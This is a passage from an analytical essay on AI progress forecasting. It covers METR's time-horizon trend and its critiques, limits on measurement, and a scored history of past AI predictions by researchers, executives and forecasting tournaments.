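The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the 60 minutes comes from before METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026 and the 12 hours comes from after. The correction cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If it also cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon by 20%, the forecast would fall to about 2.5 hours and miss by even more.

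Random error is a bigger concern. METR (2026) gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes on its revised tasks, with a 95% range from 170 to 729. If the range for Opus 4.6 was proportionally as wide, its horizon could have been as short as six and a half hours, still twice the forecast.

The forecast also depends on which period's trend a forecaster extends. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it estimated three doubling times, which give very different forecasts from the same starting point.

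| Models used to estimate the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for 5 February 2026 | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.4 hours | 48 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.2 hours | 330 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 14.8 hours | 5,000 times |

The last row comes closest to 12 hours, but this is weak evidence for the fastest trend, because METR estimated that trend partly from models released during 2025, so a forecaster in March 2025 could not have known it. The last column is a reason for caution about forecasting further ahead, since all three rates come from the same chart.

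A few months of data can mislead forecasters in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought very fast progress might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. He estimated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. This was a fair reading of the evidence he had, but Opus 4.6 passed eight hours within six months.

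### How much depends on the stopwatch

Critics have focused particularly on METR's figures for how long tasks take people. Its revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in these times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

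If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the time each further doubling takes stays the same. That doubling time would change only if the error were proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests one way this could happen, though he could not test it. METR may have had stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

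METR's curve assumes that multiplying a task's human completion time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) questions this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Fithian estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two minutes and half an hour of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

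Leading models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and 2025, going from GPT-4, which has a horizon of about 3.5 minutes on the revised tasks, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scale may account for part of their apparent speed in those years. It explains little of the growth from one hour to twelve, where Fithian finds that METR's assumption roughly holds.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broadest objection, arguing that AI ability has no scale on which each step is the same size, as each degree Celsius is. Without such a scale, people can't say whether ability is growing exponentially or slowing down. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, so the shape of a curve may depend on the measure someone chose.

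Lewis is right that no chart can establish how fast "ability" is growing. People can still forecast the measure itself, which is useful if that measure matters to them. A manager who has many six-hour programming tasks like METR's can plan with the horizon even if it is a poor measure of intelligence. The chart is less useful to a manager who wants to know about legal work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer, and METR summarises the result as similar exponential trends with very different horizons. The data for many of those areas were less reliable than for software.

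### A bend is hard to see coming

An exponential trend grows by the same percentage in each period, which nothing can do for ever. *Logistic growth* looks the same at first but levels off at a ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is

*k*(1 − *p*/*L*)

where *p* is the present level, *L* is the ceiling and *k* is the growth rate far below it. At half the ceiling, the rate has fallen by half. At a tenth of the ceiling, it has fallen by only 10%.

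Suppose a quantity starts out doubling every four months. By the time it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it doubles every 4.4 months. Few forecasters would notice such a small change, because estimates of doubling times are too imprecise. METR's 95% range for the doubling time since 2023, for example, runs from 107 to 161 days.

A forecaster who extends the growth rate measured at that point will predict a level of 72% of the ceiling about 13 months later, when the true level is 50%. That error is tolerable, but after another 13 months the forecast is more than five times the ceiling, while the true level is 90% of it.

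METR does not fit a logistic curve to its time horizons because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that with only the early part of such a curve, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Both are good reasons not to predict where a ceiling is. But smooth growth so far is almost as likely with a ceiling ten times higher than current horizons as with no ceiling, so the straight line on METR's chart is hardly any evidence about whether a ceiling lies a few doublings away.

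This argument does not help sceptics much either. The ceiling could just as well be a thousand times higher than the present level, and anyone who had predicted a ceiling at each earlier point on the chart would have been wrong every time. Sceptics need a reason to expect the trend to level off at a particular point, such as an input that is running out.

### What keeps the curve rising

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He argues that much of the recent improvement came from *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task, and from letting models reason for longer before they answer. Both began as a tiny part of companies' spending on computing, so they could be expanded very quickly. Once they make up a large part of that spending, expanding them further costs far more.

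Simple arithmetic supports his point. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the computing used to train a model, a company can increase it tenfold and use only 9% more computing in total. If it takes half, the same increase requires five and a half times as much computing in total. A trend from when the share was small would therefore be a poor guide to progress once the share is large, even if reinforcement learning worked as well as ever.

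Developers may find other sources of improvement, as they appear to have done before. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It reflects *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from later stages of training and from reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

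If that is correct, one of the main inputs stalled for almost three years while time horizons kept doubling. But Ord himself suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes it had little unseen text to test with. Still, a forecaster who expects growth to end when one input runs short has to argue that no other input will replace it.

Trends can also steepen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.9 times from Anthropic's own benchmark index, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, and was confident that faster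 growth in computing power had not caused it. If AI speeds up the work of improving AI, forecasts based on past doubling times will underestimate progress.

METR had eleven weeks inside Anthropic, but outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

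Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, Ord's argument applies to the acceleration, because spending cannot keep growing faster than the income that pays for it. METR had unusual access to a company's data but could not look much further than a year ahead. According to Infobae, it saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the following twelve months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

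### When the yardstick runs out

A measure can also become unreliable before the trend ends. When METR added its result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which the model usually fails, and few such tasks were left for the best models. If a model can do nearly everything in the set, its horizon lies somewhere beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

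Opus 4.5 already had this problem on the original tasks, only 14 of which were eight hours or longer. The upper end of its 95% range was over 21 hours, 4.4 times the estimate. When METR more than doubled the number of long tasks, the upper end fell to 2.3 times the estimate. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, suggested in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

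The measure's limits could lead people to underestimate or overestimate progress. If the chart had stopped at 16 hours, someone might have thought that progress had levelled off, as people could have with SWE-bench Verified. An enthusiast might instead extend the line to tasks that take a month or a year, though METR had no tasks of that length and no human completion times for them.

METR published an update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

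Models did poorly on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but developers find it harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. This is a reason to expect the trend to hold for some kinds of work and not others.

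### Is it a trend in the right thing?

Forecasters can correctly predict how the time horizon will grow and still misjudge how much work AI can do. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its test tasks have clear instructions and don't require interacting with other people, and models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does.

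Naam compares the benchmark with figures AI companies have published about their own research. He calculates that Google's agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes with 80% success. For OpenAI's agents, he gets about 16 minutes after allowing for vague or impossible assignments. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

A large part of this gap may come from which people were timed. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR uses. If so, a task that METR would count as 160 minutes long might take one of OpenAI's researchers only 16. The messiness of real work would then have to explain the remaining gap of three or four times.

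A constant gap also matters less than it seems. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, the horizon on real work would trail the benchmark horizon by about 20 months. Naam accepts this reasoning but argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply. If so, the delay can't be calculated by counting doublings on the benchmark.

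In September, Naam read OpenAI's first figures, which ran from January to July 2026, as showing no progress on real research tasks. The company's later figures are harder to read that way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were more successful in October than in March even on tasks twice as long. At that level of success, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend.

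Naam's 16 minutes and OpenAI's "nearly half" of tasks lasting two to four hours describe the same agents by different standards. Readers who saw only one figure would judge the agents' usefulness very differently from readers who saw only the other. OpenAI estimated the success rates itself, and they ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run its models. If researchers learned over those months which tasks to give to agents, some of the gain came from their choice of tasks.

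A strict standard can hide progress. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of ability. This is a real shortfall, but the result would be the same whether the models had narrowly missed the standard or failed badly, so it cannot show how fast models are approaching it. To find that out, Epoch would need to record how far each model fell short and repeat the test on later models.

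### One example has a trend and the other does not

Extending a trend is most reasonable when the measure is close to what people care about, the record is much longer than the forecast, the inputs can keep growing, and no known limit is near. Hurricane track forecasting does well on the first two conditions. A nautical mile of error means the same in every year and matters directly to people who must decide whether to leave. The National Hurricane Center's errors one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% since around 1990, halving roughly every 17 years. Its three-day error in the Atlantic was 81 nautical miles in 2025 and would be about 54 in 2035 if the trend continued.

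The inputs are less certain, because both kinds of model need good observations, and those require funding for satellites. The usual estimate is that weather can be predicted at most two weeks ahead, and a three-day forecast is well within that limit. A forecaster could be fairly confident that track errors will keep falling for some years, but the same trend would not justify expecting daily forecasts a month ahead.

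METR's horizon trend covers about seven years, but the fastest doubling time is based on models from only the last two. Extending the trend by a year is a reasonable bet for programming tasks that a computer can check, though the range of likely outcomes is wide. Extending it by five years, or to work that depends on judgement, requires assumptions about inputs and the benchmark for which the chart provides no evidence.

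Nobody has a trend to extend toward a cure for the common cold, because a cure has no partial score. A drug in development can't be "40% of a cure" in the way that a model can solve 40% of a set of puzzles. The closest thing to a partial score is how much a treatment shortens a cold. Pleconaril shortened colds by about a day and vapendavir by 3.5 days, but a line through those two points would be worthless because the studies tested different drugs on very different patients.

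Researchers could plot how quickly AI finds promising molecules, and that line might rise steeply, but the time to a cure depends at least as much on trials. This leaves both sceptics and enthusiasts without a trend in progress towards a cure. Sceptics cannot treat decades without a cure as evidence that AI has failed to speed up progress, because the record would look the same whether researchers were one trial or fifty years away from success. To say when a cure is likely, enthusiasts would have to estimate how long each remaining step will take, since they cannot apply the doubling time of programming tasks to medicine.

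## Who has been wrong, and in which direction?

People have been predicting when AI will achieve particular things since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Nobody can score a prediction unless it has a deadline and describes an event that other people can check. It also helps to separate predictions about test scores, products that work outside the laboratory, and effects on society, such as lost jobs or company revenue. A common hypothesis is that forecasters underestimate test scores but overestimate products and effects on society.

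### Confident predictions that failed

The best-known failures are predictions that overestimated what AI would do and how soon, and the table lists six. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts, quotes Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made his prediction at a conference in Toronto, and The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) quotes it.

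| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will "be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | They were not |
| Minsky, 1967 | "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | "Within a generation", or roughly the 1990s | It was still unsolved |
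| Hinton, 2016 | AI will outperform radiologists, so "People should stop training radiologists now" | 2021 | Hospitals hired more radiologists |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | Tesla will have "over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | It had none |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | This was not true of programming in general |

Simon's 1960 prediction is less extreme in context, because he expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage over them, such as rough manual work and face-to-face work with customers. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had fully general AI in mind. Simon was still wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980.

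The most extreme quotation from the period may be an invention. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found plain errors in the article, which called Alan Turing "Ronald". Most of the field was more cautious than its famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

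IBM's Watson is a clearer case of a test result that misled people about a product. Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and two years later IBM announced that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas was using it in its "mission to eradicate cancer". The centre shelved the project after spending $62 million, and in 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson health business. IBM set no date for that mission, so nobody can score the slogan as a forecast, but the product failed at the hospital that was supposed to show what it could do.

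The economist Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that AI would do the same tasks better than radiologists within five years or, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports it, 10 at most. His advice to stop training radiologists would have done harm if medical schools had followed it. According to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives their average salary in 2025 as $571,000.

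Those figures measure demand for radiologists, so they are only indirect evidence about how well AI reads scans. A radiologist at the Mayo Clinic told the reporter that an AI tool saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image she examines. According to The Decoder, Hinton now says that he focused too much on image analysis and was wrong about the speed, but that AI is making radiologists more efficient and more accurate. That is a fair summary of his error, but he had called the outcome "completely obvious", and forecasters who are that certain deserve more blame when they are wrong.

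Forecasts for driverless cars missed by very different amounts. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that the public would be able to ride in one within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so Brin was about three years too early. Musk's forecast missed by much more. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, reports that Tesla's taxis still had human drivers in them or following close behind.

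Amodei's forecast missed by less than Simon's, though critics often list the two together. Simon was wrong about chess by 30 years, while Amodei may have been wrong about his own company by only about a year. Amodei said in the autumn of 2025 that his forecast had come true inside Anthropic, but the company's own count in 2026 was only "more than 80%" of merged code, so even there the claim is doubtful. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much useful software people receive, as the studies of programmers showed.

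### Test scores that rose faster than expected

Forecasters have made large errors in the other direction too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, brought together 169 people for a tournament. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions and others were *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of predicting all kinds of events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks their forecasts on the first 38 questions whose answers are known. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved.

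| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four tests, and the superforecasters did so by more. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The likelihood ratios for the four results multiply to about 65 in the experts' favour, but the true combined ratio is much smaller because the results are far from independent. The same improvements in language models raised all four scores, so someone who underestimated those improvements would have got all four questions wrong for one reason.

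The superforecasters' caution usually works well. In the same tournament, individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat a simple rule that nothing will change. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, and predicting little or no change worked well on those. A rule that extended the current trend also did better than individuals. Even the median of all forecasts, which was much more accurate than a typical person's, did not clearly beat the trend rule.

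A later panel made a similar error. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from November and December 2025 of the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

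The median expert was too pessimistic, but the size of the error is less certain than it looks. The test's makers change its problems regularly, so later models could score lower on a harder set, although the 33% still stands under the question's rules. A reader commenting on the article points out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, about three more than the median forecast of 14% implied. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them.

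Bets are also useful evidence, because people who have to pay for a mistake tend to state their terms carefully. In January 2023, after ChatGPT had earned a D on one of his economics exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. He had a long record of winning public bets. In March, GPT-4 got an A on the exam ChatGPT had taken.

The blogger Scott Alexander bet in June 2022 that within three years an image generator could put the right objects in the right places. One test picture was a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. About three months later he announced that he had won, but readers objected that the pictures did not match the descriptions, and he withdrew the claim. OpenAI's image generator met the conditions in the spring of 2025, shortly before the deadline. Alexander's three-year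 forecast was correct, although readers were right that image generators could not yet do this in 2022.

### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several surprises of this kind and seem to have adjusted. The website AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 replied. The table gives the main results, as reported by Epoch AI.

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
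|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

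Two of the five test forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held down SWE-bench scores, because it believed only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI later audited the test and estimated the share at closer to 16%, so the forecasters may have misjudged the test rather than AI's abilities.

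The survey respondents made their largest error on revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure; the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many said they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure, but it grew 4.8 times. They underestimated how much customers would pay even though they followed AI closely and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

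The most detailed forecast of this period is *AI 2027*, a story published by AI Futures Project in April 2025 in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes far more intelligent than people. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group's review of its own claims about 2025, concluded that the measurable quantities were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of events in the story takes about 18 months.

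AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. The report's estimate of how much AI speeds up research was too high from the start. Progress on METR's time horizon was either slightly ahead of the forecast or only two-thirds as fast, depending on which version of the forecast is used, because the published graph contained a mistake and did not match the model behind it.

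The 65% also depends on how they combined the results. A simple average of the 15 predictions would have been 75%, but seven were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. That choice was reasonable and made their own forecast look worse, which is some reassurance given that they were grading themselves. In 2026 they revised the figure to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working value. By then they had removed some older predictions, including those for test scores in mid-2025, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that progress had caught up with the forecast.

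*AI 2027* is a detailed story more than an ordinary forecast. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, knowing that every detail made it less likely to come true as a whole. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only about an 11% chance of all being right. Errors in particular events therefore matter less than an error in the overall pace. The story's dates were close to the middle of the range that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought likely when they began writing.

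Kokotajlo wrote an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Scott Alexander judges it almost entirely right in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, but he also helped write *AI 2027* and is hardly neutral. The errors he lists are still informative. Kokotajlo predicted that American limits on chip exports to China would come in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. He therefore underestimated how soon AI would be good at Diplomacy and overestimated how soon it would affect society through propaganda, as the common hypothesis would suggest.

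In mid-August, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored its ten forecasts for the year. In January its author had chosen five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance. Several systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, and AI agents finished a Pokémon game. No AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests, which would require months of dealing with caterers, photographers and changing plans. She concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

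AI's lead over her forecast looks smaller by a simple count. Her probabilities imply that AI should do about five of the ten tasks by the end of December. By August it had clearly done two, had probably done a third, and had arguably done a fourth, writing a publishable mathematics paper. With about 60% of the forecast period gone, a steady pace would have produced three. But her qualitative judgement about mathematics is hard to dispute, because progress there went far beyond the tasks she listed.

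### Two sceptics who keep score

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed it every year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that the predictions held up well but that he was "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 thought he was a pessimist. He had predicted that something new would succeed deep learning as the big idea in AI no earlier than 2023, and he counts this as a success because language models arrived that year, though he admits he had no idea what the new idea would be.

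Most of Brooks's predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. This form favours pessimists, because such a forecast stays correct however late the event happens. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. They made up less than 8.5% in 2025, so he is right, but anybody who had planned for 30% in 2027 would have been badly wrong. Brooks himself says the date was probably far too optimistic.

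Driverless taxis are the hardest item on Brooks's list to judge. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. Waymo appears to offer one already. Brooks does not count it, because people at Waymo can send instructions to the cars and the company pays gig workers for tasks such as closing doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars helped block the streets while they waited for staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights.

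The power cut supports Brooks's view that the cars are less independent than they look. For a passenger, however, a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat is what companies had promised, and someone who relied on the 2032 date would have been surprised. Brooks's other prediction, that the taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028, is safer. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to serve ten by the end of 2026.

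Marcus also publishes predictions each year. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his prediction from early 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the ten "Marcus-Brundage tasks" by the end of that year. The tasks come from his bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and range from following a new film to making Nobel-worthy discoveries. The bet runs until the end of 2027, and a panel will have to decide what counts as success.

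He also predicted that companies would endlessly advertise AI agents in 2025 but that the agents would be far from reliable. *AI 2027* similarly predicted that agents would be impressive in selected examples but "in practice unreliable", and its authors later judged this broadly accurate. A leading sceptic and some of the boldest enthusiasts therefore agreed about how reliable agents would be in 2025, though they disagree about how long reliability will take to improve.

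### Are tests underestimated and products overestimated?

The most direct check of the hypothesis comes from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 questions whose answers were known by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low. But forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, although that could have been chance.

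This supports the first half of the hypothesis better than the second. As Prieto notes, one of the computing measures covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of new papers may depend largely on when conferences are held. Neither is a good guide to whether AI products work.

Forecasts about physical tasks provide better evidence for the second half. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares when AI reached various milestones with when experts had expected it to. The experts thought AI would write simple sorting programs in 2026, and it did so in 2021. They thought a robot would fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, but no robot had done so when Asterisk compiled the list. Experts in the 2022 tournament made a similar error outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram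 in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Several cases do not fit. Simon's chess prediction was about performance at a game, and it was 30 years too early. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Aidan McLau gives a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did. Someone who gives a 60% chance expects to be wrong four times in ten, so McLau's error was not serious.

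The most important exceptions are the forecasts for 2025. The AI Digest forecasters were about right on tests and far too low on revenue. Planned Obsolescence reports that its author was somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she calls "the reverse of the conventional wisdom". *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about SWE-bench and slightly too pessimistic about revenue. These exceptions are not independent, because the first two come from the same survey and all three concern the same year and the same few companies.

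Revenue is an effect on society, so the hypothesis needs at least one change. A company can sell access to a better model over the internet on the day it is released, and customers need only pay. Expanding a driverless taxi service to another city requires cars, depots and permits, and a hospital that wants to rely on an AI to read scans must settle who is responsible for the AI's mistakes. Forecasters seem to overestimate how quickly AI will spread where it needs new equipment or rules, and to underestimate it where customers can start using it at once. This revised hypothesis fits the cases better than the original, but that is to be expected because it was based on them. Forecasts with deadlines in the next few years would be a fairer test.

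The direction of an error also depends on who made the forecast. Simon, Minsky, Hinton, Musk and Amodei were all building or promoting AI, and all expected advances too soon. The superforecasters of 2022, who had no stake in AI, expected them too late on every test. The surprises on tests also seem to have shrunk after forecasters had been wrong a few times, so a bias found in one decade may not last into the next.

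### Why the record is misleading

A list of famous predictions is a poor sample of all predictions. People remember Hinton's remark because it was bold and wrong, while few people quote the scientists in the 1972 survey who expected human-level machines to take more than 50 years. The 2022 tournament avoids this problem because its organisers fixed the questions in advance and counted every answer, but only 38 of its 172 questions have been resolved so far. The rest have later deadlines, and many concern the large effects on society that people disagree about most.

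Vague forecasts can't be scored as right or wrong. According to Muehlhauser, John McCarthy, another founder of AI research, once said that an intelligent machine might take anything from four to 400 years, a range so wide that almost nothing could prove him wrong. When a forecast is only partly vague, its score depends heavily on the judge. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) graded ten of its own forecasts from 2025 as two hits, five partial successes and three misses. The success rate is 20% if the partial successes count as failures and 70% if they count as hits.

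Forecasters can seem to disagree when they are answering different questions, because they define general AI differently. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028, later than they had expected in August 2025, although test scores had risen quickly in between. The question requires one system to pass several tests, including an old video game and a formal version of Turing's imitation game, so the date partly depends on whether anyone will organise them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported its panel's median date for general AI as 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. It defined general AI as AI that is better than most professionals at nearly every desk job.

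Many predictions, not only those about tests, also share a cause. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one widely used collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of a group tend to read the same books and persuade each other, so if one is wrong about a date, the others will probably be wrong in the same direction. Counting their forecasts separately makes a single mistaken idea look like dozens of failures.

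Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027 is the next bold prediction to reach its deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for naming a date, restated the prediction in a form people could check, and put its probability at about 6%. If the date passes without such a system, critics can add Anthropic's prediction to the list of failed ones. But that outcome would hardly help anyone choose between Redwood's 6% and a sceptic's zero, because it would be about 94% likely on one view and certain on the other.

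## How should present limits and trends be weighed together?

A sceptic who points to a shortfall and an enthusiast who points to a trend may both have their facts right. To find out what follows from those facts, they have to turn their disagreement into a forecast, which takes six steps.

1. State the claim so that other people can check it by a certain date. "AI can't cope with extreme weather" has no deadline and no test.
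2. Say whether it concerns capability, reliability or real-world effect.
3. Ask whether the shortfall lies in the machine or outside it, for example in the length of a trial.
4. Look for a measured trend, then for its weak points, such as a ceiling on the scores or a record much shorter than the forecast.
5. Start from a *base rate*, which is how often similar things have happened before, and adjust it with Bayes' rule for the evidence in this case.
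6. Write down in advance which result would change the forecast, and by how much.

People often skip the last step and then overreact to the news. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change society slowly, describe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* how interest in their view surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people. They found this strange even though it helped their side. They argue that if one product can change someone's view of AI's trajectory, that view probably had little evidence behind it.

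### Will a learned model win on record heat by the end of 2028?

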